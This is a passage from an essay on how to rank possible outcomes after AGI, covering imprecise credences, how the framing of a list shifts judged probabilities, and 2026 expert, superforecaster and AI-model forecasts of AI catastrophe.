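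DiGiovanni (2025), in *Should you go with your best guess?*, gives the example of a pause in AI development, which might give safety researchers time to catch up or might let less careful developers take the lead. Someone who has thought hard about this may be unable to say whether a pause would raise or lower the risk of an existential catastrophe. If an open letter in favour of a pause then grows from 34,000 signatures to 40,000, that is slightly more evidence that a pause would help. It would be enough to sway someone who had judged the two effects exactly equally likely, but this person may still be undecided.

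Dropping completeness doesn't mean that anything goes. A person could make these four judgements about the outcomes after AGI, where "other" is the catch-all:

| Likelier | Less likely |
|---|---|
| Complementarity | Extinction or controlling utopia |
| Inertia or controlling utopia | Extinction or complementarity |
| Extinction or other | Controlling utopia or complementarity |
| Extinction, controlling utopia or complementarity | Inertia or other |

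No set of probabilities fits all four comparisons. Each outcome appears as often on the left as on the right, so the probabilities in the two columns must add up to the same total, and the left side can't be larger in every row. Yet Kraft and colleagues showed in 1959 that an order with this pattern can satisfy all five of de Finetti's rules. Theorists therefore replaced the fourth rule with a stronger one that forbids such patterns.

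Alon and Lehrer (2012), in *Subjective multi-prior probability*, studied rules for ordering possibilities by likelihood that don't require every pair to be ranked. They proved that, for a finite list of possibilities, any order that obeys these rules corresponds to a set of probability assignments. A ranks at least as likely as B exactly when every assignment in the set makes A at least as probable as B. A ranking with gaps can therefore be as coherent as a complete one.

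### From one credence to a set of them

An imprecise credence is a belief represented by a set of probability assignments instead of a single one. Isaac Levi proposed such sets partly because a person can be torn between opinions, as a committee can. Peter Walley started from prices. *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete* (2018) explains that he let a person's buying price differ from their selling price. Someone might pay up to 10 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if complementarity happens, sell one for 45 cents or more, and refuse to trade at any price in between.

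James Joyce's version, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) adopts, treats the set as a committee inside one person's head. Each member has exact credences that obey the rules of probability, and updates them separately when new evidence arrives. The person holds only the opinions that all the members share.

This approach distinguishes Scott Alexander's two coins, one fair and one biased in an unknown direction. Every member gives heads 50% on the fair coin, but their credences in heads on the biased coin can range from 0 to 1.

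The rule for ranking is unanimity. If *P* is the set of admissible assignments, then

A ranks above B if and only if *p*(A) > *p*(B) for every *p* in *P*.

Imagine an urn with 90 marbles, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are blue or yellow in an unknown proportion. The number of blue marbles could be anything from 0 to 60, which gives 61 possibilities. Drawing red is likelier than drawing blue in 30 of them, less likely in another 30, and equally likely in one, so we leave the two unranked. Drawing "blue or yellow" ranks above drawing red, because 60 marbles are blue or yellow in every case.

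Now suppose that someone admits four assignments for the outcomes after AGI:

| Assignment | Inertia | Complementarity | Controlling utopia | Extinction | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 10% | 1% | 9% | 20% |
| 2 | 15% | 45% | 20% | 5% | 15% |
| 3 | 10% | 30% | 20% | 25% | 15% |
| 4 | 35% | 12% | 8% | 30% | 15% |

Complementarity ranks above a controlling utopia because it is at least 1.5 times as likely in every row. The ranges alone don't establish this order because they overlap. Complementarity ranges from 10% to 45%, and a controlling utopia from 1% to 20%. These ranges would allow an assignment with complementarity at 10% and a controlling utopia at 20%, but the set of admissible assignments doesn't include one.

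This can happen when people are unsure about something that affects both outcomes equally. In the table, the combined probability of the two outcomes ranges from 11% to 65%, but complementarity always gets at least three fifths of it. Someone might defend this ranking by arguing that if AI changes work greatly and people live well, people will usually stay in control. The AI developer Teslo met in San Francisco would disagree and would want to include an assignment of probabilities that puts a controlling utopia higher, and one such assignment is enough to leave the two outcomes unranked.

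The other five pairs among the four named outcomes have no order. For example, neither inertia nor complementarity ranks above or below extinction. But "inertia or complementarity" ranks above extinction, because it is more likely in every row (70% to 9%, 60% to 5%, 40% to 25% and 47% to 30%). A person with these credences can therefore say that continuity is more likely than extinction, but can't say this about either form of continuity alone.

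### Comparisons that logic guarantees

Some outcomes can be ranked without evidence because the order holds under every coherent assignment of probabilities. If human extinction always counts as a permanent loss of human control, it can't be more likely than permanent loss of control, which also includes cases where people survive but never regain control. For the same reason, extinction within ten years of AGI can't be more likely than extinction within fifty years.

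Logic guarantees this order only under some definitions. In Borretti's scenario of a pathogen escaping from a government laboratory, no AI ever disobeys anyone. Someone who uses "loss of control" only for cases in which AI systems stop obeying people would not count this extinction as one.

Logic also limits the probability of two things both happening, even if nobody knows how they are related. Suppose there is a 70% chance that AI research becomes fully automated and a 60% chance that governments do nothing to slow it down. These add up to 130%, so the two must overlap by at least 30%. The overlap can't exceed 60%, the smaller of the two. In general, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry sets out,

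max(0, *p*(A) + *p*(B) − 1) ≤ *p*(A and B) ≤ min(*p*(A), *p*(B)).

If two events have probabilities of 70% and 60%, the probability that both happen is 42% only if the events are independent. Without knowing how they are related, we can only say that it lies between 30% and 60%, even though both starting numbers are exact. An outcome with a probability below 30% would still rank below this combination.

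However, the four outcomes after AGI don't overlap, so a coherent assignment of probabilities can put them in any order. We can use logic to rank extinction below a wider category that includes it, such as loss of control, but we need evidence to rank it against inertia.

### Who decides which assignments are admissible?

Under the unanimity rule, a single probability assignment that orders two outcomes differently from the rest can leave them unranked. Someone who admits every coherent assignment keeps only the comparisons that logic guarantees, which is close to the view that no ranking is justified, while someone who admits only one gets a complete ranking. Ranking some outcomes and leaving others unranked therefore requires a way to decide which assignments to admit.

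The ranking of Aaronson and Barak's five worlds depends on which forecasts we include. Suppose we rank one world above another only when the Metaculus forecast and both Manifold markets do, ignoring their different dates. All three put Futurama above AI-Fizzle, AI-Dystopia and Paperclipalypse, and Singularia above AI-Fizzle, which orders four of the ten pairs. If we leave out the market that its creator will settle, AI-Dystopia and Singularia also rank above Paperclipalypse. A good reason to leave it out is that its creator calls it partly an opinion poll. But it also gives Paperclipalypse a higher probability than the other two do, so someone worried about extinction might suspect another motive for excluding it.

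DiGiovanni would admit probability assignments according to principles such as fit with the evidence, a preference for simpler hypotheses, and some deference to other people. These principles are vague, so the exact boundaries of any range will be partly arbitrary, and a range such as 42% to 58% needs two exact numbers instead of one. DiGiovanni argues that choosing a single number, such as 50%, is even more arbitrary, because it means favouring one way of weighing the evidence without a reason.

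Critics also argue that if people can't justify a single probability assignment, they may not be able to justify a single set of assignments either, and may need a set of sets. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry answers that a model of belief should be only as complicated as its purpose requires, just as a gunner can ignore the moon's gravity but someone predicting tides can't.

That answer is good enough for a ranking if the order doesn't depend on the exact boundary. In the table above, complementarity would stay ahead of a controlling utopia even if someone raised every figure for the controlling utopia by a fifth and took the difference from "other". An order that disappears after a change that small deserves little trust. People who publish a ranking can list the assignments they left out and explain why, so that readers who disagree can put them back.

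### Ranges that never narrow

Precise Bayesians, who think that a rational person has a single credence in every claim, object that very wide ranges make learning impossible. Suppose someone's credence in a claim covers everything from 0 to 1, and then they see evidence that is ten times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. A committee member who started at *p* moves to

10*p*/(1 + 9*p*).

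Members at 0 and 1 stay where they are, and the others still fill everything between, so no amount of such evidence will narrow the range.

In *Against Radical Credal Imprecision*, Rinard takes this as a reason not to use the full range, even for someone with no relevant evidence. Walley agreed that the full range is useless in practice but pointed out that slightly narrower ones can work well. If the range runs from 0.1% to 99.9%, one piece of the same evidence raises the bottom to about 1%. Three independent pieces raise it to just over 50%, so every probability in the range then makes the claim more likely true than false.

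This reply limits what a defender of the middle position can say about extinction. They can't claim to know nothing about it and also expect future evidence to produce a ranking, because learning from evidence requires ruling out some extreme credences beforehand.

### Evidence that widens a range

New evidence can also widen a range. A single warning sign raised the estimates of the two officials who disagreed about extinction by AI from 0.1% and 10% to about 1% and 53%. If they were members of one person's committee, the gap between them would have grown from about 10 percentage points to more than 50. The wider gap isn't very troubling, because both members moved in the same direction and the person has learned that extinction is more likely than it seemed.

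A stranger case involves two coins. Eva and Stern, in *Comparative Opinion Loss*, describe a fair coin with heads and tails, and a second coin, with one black side and one grey, whose bias is completely unknown. Someone tosses both out of sight and reports only whether the results "match", meaning heads with black or tails with grey. A committee member who gives black a probability of *b*, and considers the tosses unrelated, now gives heads a probability of

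(*b*/2)/(*b*/2 + (1 − *b*)/2) = *b*.

Every member started at 50% for heads, but their credences in black ranged from 0 to 1, so their credences in heads now do too. If they are told instead that the results don't match, each member's credence in heads moves to 1 − *b*, and the range is just as wide. This widening is called dilation. Roger White and others consider it a serious defect, because a person who knows they will lose their 50% credence in heads whatever they learn seems to have a reason to give it up now.

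Defenders reply that the report is informative to anyone with a view about the second coin, and the set includes assignments for every possible view about it. Ten people with different exact credences in black would also disagree about heads after hearing the report, and none of them would have made a mistake. The set also contains information that the range leaves out, because the two possible reports leave the person with different sets of assignments but the same range for heads.

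Eva and Stern show that the problem extends beyond imprecise credences. A person who makes only comparisons, without numbers, can lose opinions in the same way if they follow some very basic rules. Anyone who leaves some pairs unranked must therefore accept such losses or give up one of those rules.

Dilation could also happen with evidence about AI. Suppose an official gives a 50% chance that an AI system is safe, and a testing company then reports that it is. If the company gives the right verdict with probability *r*, whether or not the system is safe, the official's credence becomes *r*. An official with no idea how reliable the company is ends up with a range from 0 to 100%. One who knows only that the company is at least as accurate as a coin toss ends up with a range from 50% to 100%. The official can avoid dilation here by finding out how reliable the company is before relying on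 its report.

### Why not use a best guess?

Another objection is that people always have some hunch about which assignments are more plausible, and that ignoring it wastes information. They could instead weight the assignments by plausibility and average them, which would leave no outcomes unranked. With equal weights, the four assignments in the earlier table average 30% for inertia, 24.25% for complementarity, 17.25% for extinction and 12.25% for a controlling utopia.

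DiGiovanni answers that the weights need a justification too. Someone who can't say which way of weighing the evidence is best usually can't say how much better one is than another. In the example, giving assignment 2 half the weight and splitting the rest equally would put complementarity first, with about 31%, and inertia second, with 25%. Without a justification for those weights, the average would depend on an arbitrary choice that the result doesn't show. A person forced to name a number can still name one, but that doesn't mean they should have believed it beforehand.

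Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities Should Be Sharp*, argues that perfectly rational agents always have exact credences, because people without them may turn down a pair of bets that together guarantee a profit. Whether they would depends on their decision rule, and some rules for imprecise credences forbid turning down both bets.

A more practical objection is that skilled forecasters who give exact probabilities for geopolitical events do better than chance, so a similar method might also work for AGI. DiGiovanni accepts their record but doubts that it carries over to a world unlike any that forecasters have predicted before. That record also doesn't show that more decimal places are always better. In *You probably already like imprecise probabilities*, Clifton imagines a friend who puts the chance of rain tomorrow at 0.50496847. Most people would find the last digits silly, and Clifton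 concludes that the real question is how imprecise a belief should be in a given case.

DiGiovanni doesn't claim to have answered that question for the far future, and the general case for imprecision can't settle it for AGI. If the evidence supports 15% to 20% for extinction and 30% to 40% for inertia, inertia is more likely. If it supports 1% to 60% for both, they can be ranked only if every probability assignment the evidence allows puts them in the same order.

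## How the way a list is drawn up changes the order

A person can change which outcome comes first by redrawing the list, without changing their mind about how likely anything is. Suppose someone gives complementarity 40%, inertia 25%, extinction 20% and a controlling utopia 15%, leaving out the catch-all for simplicity. Complementarity comes first. A colleague then points out that it covers two different futures, one in which most people supervise AI systems and one in which most people do jobs that customers want a human to do. The person thinks these are equally likely and lists them separately at 20% each. Inertia now comes first with 25%, and extinction ties with both of them for second.

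Some comparisons stay the same when complementarity is split. Inertia is more likely than extinction on both lists, because the split affects neither. But calling inertia "the most likely outcome" compares it with every other entry, so editing the list can make that claim true or false.

### Outcomes that overlap

The four outcomes can overlap because each is defined by a different feature of the world. Inertia is about how fast daily life changes, complementarity about whether anyone still needs people's work, extinction about whether people survive, and a controlling utopia about who governs. In a country where AI systems have written every law for twenty years and parliament passes them unread, people might live well and still commute to the same offices and sit the same exams. That country would fit both inertia, because daily life has changed so little, and a controlling utopia, because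 AI systems govern.

Together, the questions form a proper partition. If people die out, the other three questions don't arise. If they survive, change is either slow or fast, their work is either needed or not, and either people or AI systems govern. That makes 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 kinds of world, or nine with extinction. Inertia and complementarity are roughly one kind each. The four kinds in which AI governs count as a controlling utopia if people live well, and belong in the catch-all if they don't. The original list has no name for the last two, in which people govern but nobody needs their work, although they include both Borretti's Permanent Underclass and a democracy in which everyone lives comfortably on a public pension.

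Overlapping scenarios affect the order in other lists too. Takahashi (2023), in *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence*, describes four futures. In the "singleton" scenario, one superintelligence gains a decisive advantage over every rival. In the "multipolar" scenario, treaties or other outside forces prevent this. The "ecosystem" scenario has many interdependent AI systems that nobody can switch off, and in the "upper-bound" scenario, machines never learn to work without human instructions. Takahashi notes that the multipolar scenario could count as a subcategory of the ecosystem scenario. The ecosystem scenario would then have to be at least as likely as the multipolar one, whatever the evidence, whereas either could be more likely if the two are separate.

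### One outcome after another

One outcome can also follow another, so their order depends on the date considered. Suppose the world starts under human direction, in either inertia or complementarity. In each decade that this lasts, there is a 5% chance of extinction and a 10% chance that AI systems take over government and run a permanent controlling utopia. The chance that people are still in charge after *n* decades is then 0.85ⁿ. Extinction makes up one third of the remaining probability, and AI rule two thirds.

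| Years after AGI | Inertia or complementarity | Controlling utopia | Extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 85% | 10% | 5% |
| 50 | 44% | 37% | 19% |
| 100 | 20% | 54% | 27% |

On the same assumptions, continuity ranks first after ten years and last after a hundred. The order changes again if the question is whether each outcome *ever* happens during the century. Continuity is then at 100%, because the world starts there, while a controlling utopia is at 54% and extinction at 27%. These add up to 181% because one world can pass through two outcomes. Since extinction is permanent and continuity isn't, a longer horizon tends to move extinction up the order, even if the risk in any one decade is small.

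*Ranking the endgames of AI development* deals with this by looking far enough ahead for science to have slowed and the world to have settled. One commenter replied that a "major catastrophe" is an event, from which the world might recover into one of the other categories. The author agreed that this category was an outlier and said the categories only need to last for a few centuries or so.

A date can matter just as much in forecasts of AGI itself. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) multiplies ten conditional probabilities to get a 0.4% chance that AI will do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less by 2043. The same method gives a 41% chance by 2100.

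### Equal shares

Someone with no reason to favour any outcome might give them all the same credence, a rule philosophers call the principle of indifference. This rule gives extinction 25% on the list of four outcomes, 11% on the list of nine kinds of world, and 50% on a list with only "extinction" and "survival". Scott Alexander's claim that anyone who knows nothing about the matter should put the chance of AI destroying the world at 50% relies on the two-outcome list.

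Allyn-Feuer and Sanders illustrate the problem with a 20-sided die weighted in an unknown way. The chance of rolling a 20 could be 50%, since it either happens or doesn't, or 5%, since there are 20 faces. They prefer 5% and think AGI is more like the die than a coin. They then list 20 ways in which AI could fail to transform the economy by 2043 and two ways in which it could succeed, which suggests a neutral starting point of 2/22, or 9%. They point out that a list with two failures and 20 successes would have suggested 91%. They conclude only that their 0.4% estimate is less extreme than it looks to someone who starts from 50%.

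Futures don't divide into natural units like the die's 20 faces. Three of the 20 failures on their list involve a war: China invades Taiwan, worried foreign powers attack the creators of AGI, or a world war breaks out. Another author could have covered war with one entry or thirty.

Applied strictly, the principle gives every listed outcome the same probability, so it never ranks one above another. An order appears only when someone groups some of the outcomes, and the group with the most outcomes then ranks first. Counting scenarios therefore cannot justify a ranking.

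### How a list pulls on judgement

Few people apply the principle on purpose, but experiments suggest it influences them anyway. In 2003, the psychologists Fox and Rottenstreich asked one group for the probability that Sunday would be hotter than every other day of the next week. This wording suggests two possibilities, that it will be or that it won't. They asked another group for the probability that the hottest day of the week would be Sunday, which suggests seven possibilities, one for each day. Over three questions of this kind, 49% of people given the second wording answered with an equal share, such as one in seven, compared with 19% of those given the first.

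The effect persisted when people had some evidence. In another of their experiments, participants read part of a recommendation letter and estimated the candidate's chance of getting a job. The median estimate was 40% when the wording suggested a yes-or-no question and 23% when it suggested ten possibilities.

Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis*, suspect that a typical person starts with equal probabilities for all the events on the list and then adjusts them too little. *Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables* uses a model of this type, in which a judgement mixes the person's evidence with an equal share. In its simplest form, on a list of *n* outcomes,

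judged probability = λ × 1/*n* + (1 − λ) × *p*

where *p* is the probability that the person's evidence supports and λ is the strength of the pull towards equal shares. If *p* is 10% for extinction and λ is 0.3, the person reports 22% on a list of two outcomes, 14.5% on a list of four and about 10% on a list of nine.

In this model the pull narrows the gaps between lines on a fixed list but can't change their order, because every line gets the same bonus of λ/*n*. It can change the order of bundles of lines. Suppose someone's evidence supports transformation at 55% and continuity at 45%, but the list has five kinds of continuity and only two kinds of transformation. With λ at 0.3, the five continuity lines add up to 0.3 × 5/7 + 0.7 × 0.45, or about 53%, so continuity comes out ahead.

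Ding and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty*, repeated four of the 2003 studies with 603 Americans and found weaker effects. The average answer to the weather question was 32% with the two-way wording and 27% with the seven-way one. For the job candidate it was 60% and 48%. There was no reliable difference for a question about which company's share price would rise the most, or in a study where participants chose between a safer option and a gamble. In 2003, 23% took the gamble with the wording that suggested two possibilities and 11% with the other. In the replication, 21% and 24% did, although these participants, unlike those in 2003, had no chance of winning a real prize.

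Ding and Feldman call the replication mostly successful, while FORRT's *Partition Priming in Judgment Under Uncertainty*, an entry in an atlas of replications, records it as mixed. The replication is good evidence that the way a list is drawn up can shift the numbers people report, by about 5 points on average for the weather question and 12 for the job candidate. There is much less evidence that it shifts what they would bet on. Forecasts about AGI consist almost entirely of reported numbers, so the effect is still a reason to treat them with caution, including those from surveys that ask an expert panel to choose among three scenarios.

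### Splitting an outcome and adding a story

Splitting an outcome into parts can also affect how people judge it. In *Fault Trees* (1978, reprinted 2012), Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein asked people why cars fail to start. A cause seemed more important to people when it was listed as two separate causes.

Support theory, which psychologists proposed in 1994, explains such effects. It holds that people judge descriptions of events and not the events themselves. Each description has some support, *s*, which is roughly the strength of the evidence it brings to mind, and the judged probability of A as opposed to B is

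*s*(A)/(*s*(A) + *s*(B)).

When someone unpacks an outcome into parts, the supports of the parts usually add up to more than the support of the whole. Suppose "extinction" has a support of 2 and "survival" a support of 8, so extinction gets a probability of 2/10, or 20%. If extinction is then split into extinction through a rogue AI, an engineered pandemic and an AI-assisted nuclear war, with supports of 1.5, 1 and 1, its probability rises to 3.5/11.5, or about 30%. Unpacking survival instead would have lowered the probability of extinction. Experiments have confirmed both effects, which are weaker when people estimate how often something happens than when they give the probability of a single case.

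Splitting complementarity in two could therefore have the opposite effect to the one in the opening example. The person might judge each half separately and give each 26%, which would keep both ahead of inertia. The experiments don't establish which answer is better. Unpacking may remind people of possibilities they had wrongly ignored, or it may make them take remote ones too seriously.

Details can make an outcome seem more likely even when they make it less likely. In 1983, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman reported an experiment with 115 participants at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the probability of both a Soviet invasion of Poland and the same suspension. The combination can't be more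 likely than the suspension alone, but the typical estimate was 0.47% for the combination and 0.14% for the suspension.

In another of their experiments, students read about a businessman under police investigation and ranked four possible findings by probability. For half the students, one finding was that he had killed an employee. For the other half, that finding was that he had killed an employee to stop him talking to the police. Only 23% of the first group ranked the killing above the possibility that the businessman was a drug addict, compared with 50% of the second group. Adding a motive rules out some killings, so it should have lowered the item's rank or left it unchanged.

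People make these errors more often when a story connects the parts. Tversky and Kahneman asked students whether a man was more likely to have had a heart attack, or to have had one and be over 55, and 58% chose the combination. When the question was about two men, one who had had a heart attack and another who was over 55, 29% chose the combination.

The forecasters in Istanbul who were asked about Poland may have had a good reason for their higher estimate. The two groups were separate, and the question could have made this group think of a route they hadn't considered. But then the other group's estimate was too low, and the estimate would still depend on what the question happened to mention.

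*Conjunction Fallacy*, a post on LessWrong, recommends counting the details that a favourite futurist adds to a prediction, since added details can make it seem more likely. Of the four outcomes, extinction probably benefits most from this effect, because Soares's story about microscopic machines has a cause, a plan and an ending, while inertia has no plot. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) reports that people also overestimate how many deaths have dramatic causes. Participants thought that homicide killed about as many Americans as strokes, when strokes killed about 11 times as many.

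This can be true even if Yudkowsky is right to complain that long chains of steps make disasters look too unlikely, because the two claims concern different tasks. Someone who reads the steps as a story judges how well they fit together, so each added step can make the ending more believable. If the reader instead assigns each step a probability and multiplies them, the product is small, and the same route to extinction can seem unlikely.

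Expertise offers only partial protection. For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Tetlock had specialists work through branching scenarios for the future of countries such as Canada. As they considered more possibilities in more detail, the probabilities they gave to mutually exclusive outcomes rose to a total of more than 100%. Experts who drew on many ideas were usually better forecasters than those who relied on one big theory, but they inflated their estimates more because they found more of the scenarios plausible. Writers who produce long lists of futures after AGI may inflate their estimates in the same way.

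### Outcomes nobody has described

A list of futures can leave out the one that happens, and people are poor at allowing for this. In the study of cars that won't start, one group saw six named causes and a line for all other problems. Other groups saw only three of the six causes and the line for other problems, with a note that the named causes probably didn't cover everything. Everyone divided 100 starting failures among the lines on their list. With the shorter lists, the number under "other" should have been higher by as many failures as the first group assigned to the three missing causes, but it was higher by much less.

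| Participants | Causes left off the list | Correct share for "other" | Share they gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 students | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 47% | 14% |
| 26 students | Battery, fuel, engine | 61% | 23% |
| 16 mechanics | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 44% | 22% |

The mechanics averaged about 15 years of experience, yet they gave "other" only half the share it should have had. A later study, *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, likewise found that people who knew more about the subject were less biased but didn't fully correct for the omissions. Slovic and colleagues also report that people who saw a shortened list thought a car was less likely to fail to start for any reason.

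Doubling or tripling the catch-all in every list of AGI outcomes would be too simple, because the psychologists removed large causes on purpose, whereas someone who writes about AGI presumably includes the largest possibilities they can think of. The participants may also have assumed that whoever drew the chart had listed the main causes. But readers of a list of AGI outcomes will often assume the same about its author, with less justification, because no author has seen a world after AGI.

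We can't work out what credence undescribed outcomes should get by counting past cases, because we have no record of other civilisations that built AGI. Engineers can sometimes count. By 1980, about one in 300 new dams failed when the reservoir was first filled. That figure includes failures from causes that nobody foresaw, so an engineer can use it without being able to list them. Such causes can be hard to imagine. At the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama, a single fire damaged all five emergency cooling systems because their electrical cables ran too close together.

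A rough substitute would be to check how often old lists of predictions about technology left out what actually happened. That would at least give some evidence about how likely the catch-all is, although the result would depend on how loosely the checker matched predictions to events.

A catch-all such as "something else" also makes it harder to learn from evidence. If daily life hardly changes in the five years after AGI, that counts in favour of inertia and against rapid complementarity. But people can't tell whether it favours "something else", because they can't say how likely so little change would be under an outcome they haven't described.

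When someone describes a new outcome, its credence should come out of the catch-all if the description tells people nothing about the old outcomes. If the catch-all has 20% and a reader gives the Permanent Underclass 8%, the catch-all falls to 12%, and the other outcomes keep their credences and their order. A catch-all of 5% would have been too small, because part of the 8% would have had to come from outcomes about which the reader had learned nothing.

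The catch-all category, "something else", can end up in first place. If it gets 30% and four named outcomes share the other 70%, the most likely of the four could have as little as 18%. But "something else" covers any number of different futures, so ranking first doesn't make it a rival prediction.

### Better lists

The simplest improvement is to fix a date and draw explicit boundaries, so that someone who knew everything about the world in, say, 2060 could put it on exactly one line of the list. The "endgames" post comes close to this standard. It builds its list from a tree of yes-or-no questions and checks that the branches cover every case. A "major catastrophe" must set technology back at least a century, and an "AI takeover" must leave people with no means of regaining control. Even so, the post says to expect many ambiguous worlds, and one commenter thought a single fictional future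 could fit any of four categories. Explicit boundaries let two people find out whether they disagree about the world or only about the labels, though they don't make the list less arbitrary.

A forecaster can also estimate the same outcome on several lists. In the earlier example, extinction got 22% on a list of two and 14.5% on a list of four. In the simple model, the gap of 7.5 points equals λ × (1/2 − 1/4), so λ is 0.3. Removing the equal share from the first answer leaves (0.22 − 0.15)/0.7 = 0.10, the 10% that the evidence supported. Real answers are much less tidy, and people who remember their first number may repeat it. But if an outcome moves from first to third when the list gets longer, its rank in either version deserves little weight.

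Giving ranges instead of exact numbers doesn't solve the problem. *Partition priming in judgments of imprecise probabilities* reports two studies in which people's lower and upper estimates also depended on how the question divided the possibilities. Someone who follows the previous position and accepts a set of probability assignments still has to ask whether the list influenced which ones seemed acceptable.

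The catch-all deserves as much effort as the named outcomes. If a report spends ten pages on extinction and one sentence on "other", the experiments on unpacking suggest that readers will underrate "other". An easy correction would be to ask someone else to spend an afternoon listing what it might contain.

The safest rankings compare claims that stay the same however long the list is. "Continuity is more likely than transformation" seems to be such a claim, since in the opening example it holds by 65% to 35% however finely anyone divides the two sides. But it still depends on whether the author counts worlds in which people govern but nobody needs their work as continuity or transformation. If those worlds have a probability of 25%, other continuity worlds 40% and other transformation worlds 35%, then counting them as transformation changes the result from 65% to 35% in favor of continuity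 to 60% to 40% in favor of transformation.

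## What experts, forecasters and AI models say

If hundreds of informed people independently ranked the outcomes in the same order, that would be some evidence for that order, even if none of them could defend every step. Several organisations have surveyed such people about the future of AI, but no survey asked about inertia, complementarity, extinction and a controlling utopia as such, so we can only infer an order from answers to other questions.

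The main source for 2026 is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute started in June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg et al., 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts, including much-cited computer scientists, economists, AI company staff and policy specialists. Members of the public also take part, as do superforecasters, whose forecasts in past tournaments were unusually accurate, mostly on short-range political and economic questions. Narayanan, who considers extinction forecasts too unreliable for policy, co-authored the paper.

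### How much change by 2040?

In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked the panel how important AI will be by 2040 on a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. The scale puts credit cards at level 7 (a "technology of the decade"), electricity at level 8 (the century), agriculture at level 9 (the millennium) and the rise of humans at level 10 (the epoch). The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives the average probabilities for the top three levels, and the first row below shows the remaining probability.

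| Impact of AI by 2040 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Level 7 or lower | 30% | 34.5% |
| Level 8, like electricity | 35% | 34% |
| Level 9, like agriculture | 24% | 23% |
| Level 10, like the rise of humans | 11% | 8.5% |

Experts give level 8, an impact the size of electricity's, a 35% chance, and they give the larger impacts of levels 9 and 10 the same chance combined. Level 8 therefore ranks first among the individual levels, but this offers only limited support for Narayanan and Kapoor's comparison with electricity. The order also isn't very stable. Superforecasters most often chose level 7 as the likeliest in the summer of 2025, and level 8 nine months later.

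The levels measure how much AI changes the world, not what kind of world results. Level 10 could mean extinction or a controlling utopia, and level 8 could mean that most people have better jobs or that many have no job.

These forecasts also cover worlds in which AGI hasn't arrived by 2040. The institute defines AGI as AI that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such AI exists. If so, the median expert gave a 25% chance that this happens by 2039. Multiplying the two gives roughly a 20% chance of AGI by then.

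The answers therefore don't establish which outcomes are more likely after AGI. An expert who gives AGI a 20% chance could be certain that it would bring a change at least as large as agriculture, or certain that it would bring one like electricity. Both views fit the answers, because levels 9 and 10 together have 35% and level 8 also has 35%.

### Forecasts of a global catastrophe

In its next survey, in May and June 2026, LEAP asked about an AI-caused catastrophe that kills over a tenth of the world's population within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* compares a future in which AI progresses slowly up to 2030 and remains a capable assistant with one in which it progresses rapidly and matches or surpasses the best people at cognitive and physical tasks. In September, the institute published forecasts by four AI models on a similar question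 in *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026).

| Median forecast | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, if progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Experts, with no assumption about progress | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Experts, if progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| AI models, with no assumption about progress | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |

The experts' forecast for rapid progress is the most useful for ranking outcomes after AGI because it comes closest to assuming that AGI exists. If someone considered only slow progress, with a 1% risk, and rapid progress, with a 5% risk, they would reach the overall figure of 2% by giving rapid progress a 25% chance. The 2% figure is therefore too low as an estimate of the risk if AGI arrives.

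Even so, 5% is low enough to rule out sudden extinction as the most likely outcome. A catastrophe here means that at least a tenth of people die within five years, so extinction counts as one unless it happens too slowly to meet that threshold. An expert who gives such a catastrophe a 5% chance by 2050 can't give sudden extinction by then a higher one. That leaves at least 95% for the other outcomes, but the forecast doesn't show which of them is most likely.

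This conclusion holds for the median expert but not for everyone on the panel. Half the experts gave 5% or more, and someone with Soares's view of AI would give far more.

The models' forecast of 6% by 2050 is the median of four forecasts, which range from 1.5% for Anthropic's Opus 5 to 7.5% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The mean, calculated from these figures, is about 5.25%. Both the median and the mean are well above the experts' 2%. The institute takes the models seriously partly because one of them matched superforecasters on the institute's own forecasting test in July 2026.

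The four models' estimates are not independent, though. Two of the models come from OpenAI and two from Anthropic, and all four were presumably trained on much the same public writing about AI risk, including earlier expert forecasts. Agreement between the models and the experts would therefore be weak evidence that both are right. The threefold difference between their estimates is also hard to interpret, but it doesn't affect the conclusion that extinction isn't the most likely outcome by 2050.

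Some surveys report much higher chances of catastrophe because they use a lower threshold for it. The University of Queensland (2026) reported that experts consider 18 of 24 AI risks more than 10% likely to cause catastrophic outcomes within five years if nobody acts to reduce them. In that survey, a million deaths, $100 billion in financial losses or a global collapse of democracy and civil rights counted as catastrophic, while LEAP's definition requires over 800 million deaths.

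A lower threshold doesn't explain all of the difference. LEAP experts also estimated the chance of a single event caused by AI that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The median expert gave a 62% chance of one by 2050 and, if one happens, a one in four chance that it comes by 2031. Together, these imply about a 16% chance by 2031. If the 18 risks in the Queensland survey were independent, a 10% chance for each would give an 85% chance that at least one causes a catastrophe. The two groups can both be right only if the same few disasters account for most of those risks, or if efforts to reduce the risks work very well.

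### Earlier disagreements about extinction

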